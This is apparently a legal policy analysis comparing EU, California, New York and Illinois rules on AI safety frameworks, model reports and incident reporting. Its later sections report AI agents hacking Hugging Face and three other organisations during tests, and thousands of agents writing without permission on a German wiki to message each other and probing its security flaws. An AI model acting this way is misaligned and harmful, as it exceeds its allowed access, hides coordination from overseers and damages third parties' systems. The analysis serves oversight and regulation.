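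Companies often discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it, so the timing of a change doesn't by itself prove bad faith. Anthropic defended the insider change by arguing that the weapons risk came mainly from users getting around the filters, not from employees stealing the model. Some revisions have also made its policy stricter. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review, and in July it began to require public notice of redactions.

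The competition argument is much stronger against pausing than against disclosure. A company can lose its lead in a six-week delay, but a Risk Report with its trade secrets removed gives competitors little. Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge to pause therefore don't justify publishing less about the risks it decides to take, or applying a weaker standard on the day it is announced. A notice period of a month or two for changes that loosen a framework would let employees and outsiders object before the changes take effect, and the company could still tighten its safeguards immediately.

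## Safety frameworks and model reports required by law

American laws on safety frameworks mostly require a company to follow whatever framework it has written. EU law also requires the company to keep the risk down, whatever its framework contains, but most of the evidence goes to a regulator and not to the public.

### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four extra duties: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Safety frameworks and Model Reports come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to fulfil Article 55. The article itself doesn't mention them. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had about five to 15 companies in mind.

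Meta didn't sign, so it doesn't have to write a safety framework or a model report, though it still has the four duties. xAI signed this chapter, so it has promised to write both documents.

### What an EU framework contains

Every signatory must address four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

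The company divides each of the four risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and depend on what the model can do, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical, the top cyberattack level in OpenAI's published framework, so OpenAI seems to need a higher tier in the framework it sends to the AI Office.

The framework describes the safeguards for each tier and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model and someone may get around the safeguards. The framework also forecasts, as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It also states who is responsible for what. One way to meet the Code's rules on responsibility includes putting an executive who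 doesn't also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, and assess the risks again.

### From training plan to release

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model learns on 1 March 2027 that its training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and plans to release the model on 1 September. If it does everything as late as the rules allow, its calendar looks like this:

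| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after it knows | 15 March 2027 |
| Give the framework final internal approval | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after approval | 19 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 1 September 2027 |
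| Give it the full report after an interim one | Up to 15 business days later | 22 September 2027 |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | 1 March 2028 |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | 1 September 2028 |

The AI Office would have the framework for more than four months before release, which is enough time to question it, but the Model Report could arrive on release day. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for approval, so millions of people may already be using the model while officials are still reading the report.

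A company can use the 15-day extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model and any new information that changes the wider risks.

### The Model Report

In a Model Report, a company justifies releasing a particular model. The report describes the model's design, training and abilities, and how the company has used it, including to build or check other models. It also includes the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. If the justification depends on outsiders being unable to remove the model's refusals, for example, the company should say so, and it must update the report if somebody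 removes them.

In its model report, the company includes all test results relevant to the risks, explains how it ran and scored the tests, and adds at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Five may be too few to reveal a failure. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in one of OpenAI's cyberattack tests, so five random examples would have only about a 36 per cent chance of including a failure (1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 0.36). An official would need 34 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must add any example that matters for understanding a risk, so it isn't allowed to leave out a serious failure just because it wasn't in the random sample.

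The company also describes in the report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. It must also tell the AI Office about discoveries that change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. Although all of this would interest competitors, the company may redact only what national security law requires, and relies on the AI Office to keep the rest confidential.

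The company must make an update when it has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. If a planned change to the model would undermine the justification, as giving it new tools might, the company must finish a new risk assessment and the update before releasing the change. The company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

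In its yearly review of the framework, the company must record each time it failed to follow the framework, and why. Officials would probably learn more from this record than from the framework itself. But the Code's rule on notifying the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, so officials would apparently have to ask for the review.

### Outside evaluators, and when a company can skip them

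Independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model. The evaluators need adequate access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. "Independent" means, among other things, not depending financially on the company. The definition doesn't settle whether an evaluator qualifies if most of its income is fees from one developer.

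A company may go ahead without qualified evaluators if it searches for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After release, the company must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

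Companies can skip much of this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher, apart from negligible differences, on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A small, cheap version of an existing model might qualify. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary for it. This avoids repeating work, but it lets the company use short tests it runs itself to decide whether thorough ones are necessary. The earlier model may also never have had a full assessment. Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can be used for comparison as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

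### What the European public receives

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

A company could argue that a summary is never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full text. Outside researchers could reply that they often find mistakes in safety tests, but only when they can read about the tests. The researchers' argument seems stronger to me on risk grounds, but the Code gives no standard for choosing between the two, and the company is the first to decide whether a summary is necessary.

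### California's public documents

SB 53 relies largely on requiring developers to publish information. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

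The framework must cover only catastrophic risk, which California's law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely directs the model doesn't clearly fit any of these. The EU's definition covers such an attack, as well as mass manipulation, which California's leaves out.

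A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report by the day of release. A small developer's report contains seven simple facts, none of them about danger, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

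A company has some control over when it owes a new report, because it explains in its own framework how it decides that a modification is "substantial". A company that updates its model every few weeks could set a high threshold.

Releasing a model to a few selected customers counts as deployment, but giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't. The Illinois General Assembly's text adds research to these exceptions.

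For models that a company uses internally, California relies on confidential reporting. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. Californians can't obtain the summaries through a public records request. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", the developer summarises only the assessments it has made, and how often it makes them depends mostly on its framework.

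The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

This ban covers more than the duty to follow the framework. Suppose a company promises outside testing before every release, but only in a voluntary policy separate from its legally required framework. Skipping the testing once would not violate the framework, but then telling the public that outsiders had tested the model would probably be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

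### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats most of California's disclosure rules, often word for word. But it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten topics (New York State Senate, 2026), while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. New York also requires developers to get the agreement of DIGIT, the new state office, if they want a different schedule for their internal-use summaries, whereas California lets them set their own.

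New York also requires large developers to file a statement disclosing their owners and to renew it at least every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, including former owners from the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only those who own 50 per cent or more. Large developers also share the cost of running the scheme.

The greatest difference between the two laws may appear later, because DIGIT can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting duties, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives no California agency an express power to prescribe what a framework contains.

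Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the rules on frameworks and audits start a year later. Large developers send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

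From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. As Carahsoft describes it, the audit verifies whether a developer follows its own framework but does not assess the framework's quality, so a developer with low standards could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

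OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### The EU's documents and California's side by side

A company can write one framework for both the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53. But different people will read the framework in each place, and they will see different amounts of it.

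| | EU Code of Practice | California, large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the framework | AI Office, in full; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions |
| Changes to the framework | To the AI Office within five business days, with reasons | Published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Test results at release | All relevant results, methods and random examples | Summaries |
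| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions; available reports go to the AI Office | The company states how far outsiders took part |
| Internal use | Part of the framework and the Model Report | Part of the framework; confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| After release | Updates, at least every six months for the most capable models | New report only for a substantially modified version |
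| Permitted redactions | Only where national security law requires them | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties |

In California, a journalist can read a company's thresholds, compare them with last year's and ask why they changed, but can't check whether a test was sound, because she sees only a summary of the result. If the company redacts something, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years.

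The AI Office can examine the test itself, but it may know little about a model that a company uses for months before release, because the Model Report isn't due until the model reaches the market. California's Office of Emergency Services should learn about such a model earlier, but only from a summary without the test data that the AI Office will eventually receive.

The Californian documents are on the web, so a journalist in Paris can read them and may learn more about a model from California's law than from the EU's. The AI Office can compare these public documents with the full Model Report, which makes it unusually well placed to notice a misleading summary. The Act's confidentiality rules restrict what it can publish about its findings. Such comparisons would also take staff time, and the experts who drafted the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

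### How a company's own framework binds it

In the American states, a framework becomes binding because breaking it violates the statute. If a company writes that it will test every new model for 20 working days but stops after 12, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The state doesn't have to show that 20 days were necessary or that the shorter test hurt anyone.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. "We test each model for 20 working days" is easier to break, and easier to check, than "we test each model appropriately", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the second sentence. The law may therefore make frameworks less informative than the voluntary ones were. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework, which critics call weaker than its voluntary policy. That fits this pattern, although a company may have other reasons to separate its legal duties from its ambitions.

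New York's requirement of detail pushes the other way, and so does the Code's insistence on measurable tiers.

### May a company write a weak framework?

A hypothetical framework counts a model as dangerous only if it can design, build and release a biological weapon without human help. If a model reaches that point, the company will "consider additional safeguards". The framework covers the other required topics briefly but truthfully.

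This is probably lawful in California. SB 53 requires the company to have thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be. The attorney general could object that the law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and that a promise to consider something doesn't mitigate any risk. The company could fix this by naming one modest safeguard. It would have to write a longer, more detailed framework in New York, but that framework could still set low standards.

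A signatory of the EU Code would have more trouble using a threshold that ignores help for beginners. The Code expressly counts it as a risk if a model makes it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons, and that threshold would leave out part of this risk. The framework must also be "state of the art", and the company must justify the level of risk it accepts. Even if the company left the Code, Article 55 would still require it to reduce the risk.

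The European standard could weaken, however, because it depends partly on the companies it regulates. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, and the "state of the art" as something beyond that. If all the leading companies lowered their standards together, best practice would fall too. Research outside the companies would then have to keep the state of the art from falling.

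Anthropic's decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard is a more realistic test. The Code requires a signatory's security goal to include insider threats, which it defines with mention of senior managers and senior researchers, so a signatory can't leave insiders out altogether. It is less clear whether a signatory may plan only for less skilled insiders, because the Code ties the goal to the model's capabilities and doesn't specify how skilled an insider to expect.

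### May it weaken one the week before a release?

In the earlier example of the model due for release on 1 September 2027, the company's framework requires filters that block 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a standard test. On 25 August the filters block 96 per cent. The company lowers the requirement to 95 per cent that day and releases the model on schedule.

If it had released the model without changing the framework, it would have broken SB 53. With the change, it probably hasn't. The law lets a company modify its framework and gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, in this case until 24 September. For more than three weeks after the release, the public might see only the old figure. (Anthropic's voluntary promise to publish changes by the day they take effect is stricter than the statute.)

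When the company releases the model, its transparency report must summarise what it did to follow its framework. If readers can find only the 99 per cent version, a claim to have complied could mislead them, so it would be safer to publish the change at once. The attorney general might also argue that an unpublished change doesn't count, because the law requires the company to follow and publish the same framework. But the 30-day rule suggests that a change can take effect before it is published.

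The justification doesn't have to be good, but it can't be materially misleading. A company that wrote "New research shows that 95 per cent is enough" would be taking a risk if internal messages showed that it had simply failed its test. It would be lawful under SB 53, though embarrassing, to write "We couldn't reach 99 per cent and didn't want to delay". New York's text has the same 30-day rule. An Illinois auditor would presumably find that the company followed the framework in force on the day.

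In the EU, the answer depends partly on how one reads the deadline for approving a framework. A signatory must have its framework approved at least two weeks before release. That requirement would have little effect if the signatory could rewrite the framework a week later, but the Code's separate rule on updates has no waiting period. The signatory must send the AI Office the new version, with an explanation of how and why it changed, within five business days. For a change on 25 August, the deadline is 1 September, the day of the release.

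Whatever the timing, the company would have to defend the lower figure. Its updated framework must be at least state of the art, and its Model Report must show that the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The company could defend the figure if it had found that the old test exaggerated the danger, or if it had added another safeguard. Defending it would be hard if the only new fact was a failed test, although the AI Office would probably object after the model was on sale.

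### Proposals for minimum standards

A bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026 would require safety frameworks in New York to meet minimum standards (New York State Senate, 2026). DIGIT would have until July 2028 to write standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and would review them every year. The attorney general could then object to a weak framework even if the company followed it fully.

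In California the debate has been more about evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about the risks before passing stricter laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, among other choices. It recommends that the state strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

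These recommendations are the writers', not the state's. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested. Their case for gathering evidence first is reasonable when nobody knows which precautions work, but weaker where the law doesn't produce that evidence. Under SB 53, officials receive summaries of risk assessments, not the tests behind them. California's Department of Technology must make its own first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but they need only cover whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

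## Incident reports

European and American law differ on which events a developer must report. In the EU, a developer must report even a single death that a model helped to cause. California's list of reportable events is shorter, and most of them count only if someone has died or been injured. A company whose model is stolen may therefore have five days to tell the AI Office in Brussels but no duty to tell California.

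### What counts in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, requires only that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to a death or another of the listed harms. Harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious", and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both "serious" and "irreversible", but neither condition applies to infringements of fundamental-rights law.

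The word "indirectly" makes this reporting duty broad. Suppose the medical assistant from Porto tells a woman with chest pain to see a doctor on Monday, and she dies on Sunday. The Porto company built the assistant and wrote its instructions, but the model produced the advice. If the model carries systemic risk, its developer probably has to report the death. The duty applies to developers of models that could do large-scale harm, but it also covers smaller incidents, such as a single death.

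Other parts of the definition are harder to apply. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised it for this. It is unclear, for example, how much damage makes harm to property "serious". The European Commission (2025) wrote draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only the separate reporting duty of makers of high-risk systems under Article 73 and expressly excludes the duty of model developers under Article 55.

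*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety and security chapter, contains the most detailed rules for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It adapts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident to models, so that the test is whether "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the harm. It also specifies that harm to health can be mental.

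The Code then adds "a serious cybersecurity breach" to the Act's list, giving cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. A company could therefore argue that a breach which causes none of the harms in Article 3(49) isn't a serious incident, even if it appears in the Code's list of deadlines. That would be an awkward argument for a signatory, because there would be little reason to mention weight theft if it had to be reported only when it also caused one of those harms, such as a death or the shutdown of a power station.

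### The Code's deadlines

Signatories send their first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The time they have depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft and cyberattacks | 5 days |
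| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the incident occurs. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report, so the company can't wait for proof. "Exceptional circumstances" can excuse a late report.

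The first report covers:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's role
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company notes anything it doesn't know yet. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report also explains the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

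A final report must also mention related patterns, for example in "near misses", where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss on its own doesn't require a report, but signatories have to take it into account when they assess their models.

Meta has no fixed deadline for reporting incidents because it did not sign the Code of Practice. Article 55 still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Meta could reasonably argue that a quiet theft of model weights isn't a serious incident.

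The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, points out that the template has no clear field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last. It also compares the scheme to Europe's rules on data breaches, under which a company that reports a breach doesn't automatically face a penalty. The Commission likewise doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance matters because a company that expected a fine for every report would have a strong reason not to classify incidents as serious.

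### California's four kinds of incident

California uses the term "critical safety incident". The statute, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
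- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a company doesn't have to report that its model lied in a test set up to see whether it would.

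The catastrophic-risk item seems to require harm on the scale the law uses to define such a risk (more than 50 people or $1 billion), so the death in the Porto example wouldn't qualify. It wouldn't fit any of the other three items either, because nobody stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, and the model didn't deceive the developer. In the EU, the same death would require a report within 10 days.

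Every developer of a frontier model, including smaller developers that don't have to publish a safety framework, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report similar incidents with models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

When a developer discovers that an incident creates an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute applies this rule to harm that is about to happen, although National Law Review describes it as covering incidents that involve death or serious injury. A death that creates no further danger falls under the 15-day rule.

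The 24-hour rule is less useful than it looks because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds require harm that has already occurred. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and announce that they will use them to attack a hospital the next day. The theft isn't a critical safety incident until somebody is injured, so on a literal reading this law doesn't require the developer to warn anyone, though most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

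California's form is also much shorter than the EU's. It requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to provide scheduled updates or explain the root cause. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

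Californians can't obtain individual reports through a public records request. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. There are so few frontier developers that it may be hard to say anything specific about an incident without revealing whose it was.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to DIGIT, while California allows 15 days. The act copies most of California's disclosure rules, so it probably uses California's narrow definition of an incident too. If so, New York will receive reports earlier than California does, but they will cover the same few kinds of events.

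Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's scheme, so a developer there probably faces a similar test. Its independent audits, which start in 2028, could reveal more, because an auditor checking whether a company followed its own procedures may come across an incident the company wrongly decided not to report.

### Stolen weights

On 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its most capable model, but nobody is hurt. The developer has signed the Code and sells the model in Europe. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model is above every threshold.

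| Rule | Does the theft fit? | Who must hear, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: death or harm to health | No | – |
| AI Act: critical infrastructure | No | – |
| AI Act: fundamental-rights law | Perhaps, if the intruders also took users' personal data | AI Office, without undue delay |
| AI Act: property or the environment | Arguable | AI Office, without undue delay |
| Code: cybersecurity breach | Yes | AI Office, by 6 March |
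| California: access to weights | No, because there is no death or injury | – |
| California: catastrophic risk | No | – |
| California: loss of control | No, because there is no death or injury | – |
| California: deception | Only if the model deceived its developer and so materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March |
| New York | Probably the same as in California | DIGIT, within 72 hours, if the theft counts |
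| Illinois | Probably the same as in California | Nobody, unless the theft counts |

It is hard to say whether the theft of a model's files counts as harm to property under the AI Act, because the developer still has the files and has lost only the secrecy that made them valuable. California's statute says that property can be "intangible", but the theft doesn't fit its catastrophic-risk category, which requires the model itself to do something, such as commit a cyberattack or evade control. That category might apply if the model had copied itself to an outside server and the company's loss exceeded $1 billion.

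The theft is a clearer case under the Code. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, so the company would have to report even if the intruders had only opened the files. The Code's test is what the model's involvement "led to", but the AI Office is unlikely to accept the argument that the theft falls outside this test because human thieves caused the breach. The Code gives weight theft as an example, and the definition explicitly covers outsiders.

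If the company files its first report on 6 March, its updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. It can't get the weights back, because the thieves may have made copies, but it can stop sending updates once the incident is resolved. Under the Code, this means the company has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. If it finishes these steps on 10 May, its final report is due by 9 July, even though the thieves may still have the model.

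Now suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital in late August and a patient dies. The developer learns of this on 1 September. Because the theft has now resulted in a death, it is a critical safety incident in California, and the developer has until 16 September to report it. If more patients are in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The AI Office would have known about the theft since March.

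California's approach of requiring a report only after an injury gives little warning when a frontier model's weights are stolen, because the thieves can remove the model's safeguards and pass it on before anyone is hurt. The approach makes more sense for intrusions in general. They are common, many do no damage, and an office that received a report on each of them might overlook a serious one. Theft of weights shouldn't be common, so this concern applies less to it.

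A large developer has no duty to tell the state about every theft. It could create one by promising to do so in its safety framework, but SB 53 would then require it to keep that promise, which gives it a reason not to make the promise.

### The incidents of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during testing, came to light in July 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had also intruded into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

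According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. If the Code's deadline for cyberattacks applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to send the AI Office its first report.

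Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", the Reuters journalist Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no dates, so their statement doesn't show whether OpenAI met the deadline. They expected more information from the companies and hadn't decided whether to follow up more formally. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, although the officials' earlier account sounds more like a conversation than a completed report.

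EU law may have required the two companies to report the intrusions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the duty to report already existed, although the Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August. Both companies have signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report, and an intrusion into another company's systems is plainly a cyberattack. Under the Act alone, they had to report the intrusions only if these seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental-rights law, for example by exposing personal data. Either way, the duty applies only if the Act covers the models, which is disputed because the companies were testing them.

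California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The state's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the attack would have to do harm on the scale the definition sets. The remaining possible ground for a report is deception. The exception for evaluations might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. But an agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving the people who built it, and the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

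### The report on the German wiki

OpenAI also filed a report on an earlier incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to leave messages for one another. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), four researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German* reports that the agents had permission to read the wiki but not to write on it.

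The researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. The following Monday a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required the report. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and messages on a little-used wiki hardly count as serious harm to property. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells training on the Act, suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more. He also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly. This delay doesn't show that they were late in telling the Commission, because the Code sets no deadline for telling the public.

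He is probably right about Article 3(49), but he doesn't consider the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches. Agents that write where they have no permission and try to exploit a site's flaws come close to that category, though it is unclear whether the breach was "serious". OpenAI had good reason to report it in case it was.

California's law would probably not have required a report even if the agents had caused more trouble. It covers only deception of the developer, and The Brussels Times describes the agents as deceiving the site's security systems.

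### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers therefore conclude the Act doesn't cover incidents during testing. Their argument is that only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents, and if an unreleased model isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, it can't be one with systemic risk either.

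Signing the Code doesn't clearly change this. Signatories promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing. But the Code's glossary defines a "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so whether testing is covered still depends on the Act's definition.

On the opposing view, the exemption protects research inside a test environment, and the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. This fits the exemption's purpose, which is to give laboratories freedom to experiment. If a model escapes and hacks someone's server, the harm to the owner is the same whether or not the model was a prototype. But the wording makes this view difficult to defend, because the exemption ends when someone places the model on the market. An escaped model isn't on the market in any ordinary sense, because nobody has supplied it to anyone.

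Other parts of the Act support the Commission's position more strongly. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). Under the Act's preamble, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers of general-purpose AI*). A preamble can help interpret a law but can't create a duty that the articles leave out. A defender of the exemption could also reply that "development" here means further work on models already on sale.

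The EU AI Act must cover at least some unreleased models, because under Article 52 a developer may have to notify the Commission of a large model months before its release. The most natural reading is that it covers those the developer intends to sell. On this reading, a developer would have to report an incident with a model it plans to sell next year, but perhaps not one with a model it built purely for research. The courts haven't ruled on any of this.

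The exemption may not apply to some of the July incidents, because it covers models only "before" they reach the market. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal model. If either named model was on the EU market when it was tested, Anthropic would need a different argument for that intrusion. It has a stronger case for applying the exemption to the internal model.

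It is also unclear how much the incidents affected the EU, and the Commission was still asking about this in November. Hugging Face is an American company, but the wiki is German.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the dispute as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office found them insufficient and made formal requests. A company that provides documents voluntarily avoids arguing over the exemption without conceding that it had to provide them.

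California's law has no general exemption for testing. It applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model, and the state's incident report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. If an agent escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would probably have to report it in California, whatever European courts decide about the AI Act.

### Incidents that nobody reports in time

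Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the AI Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she didn't accuse the companies of hiding incidents. She said they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that other companies have had incidents too.

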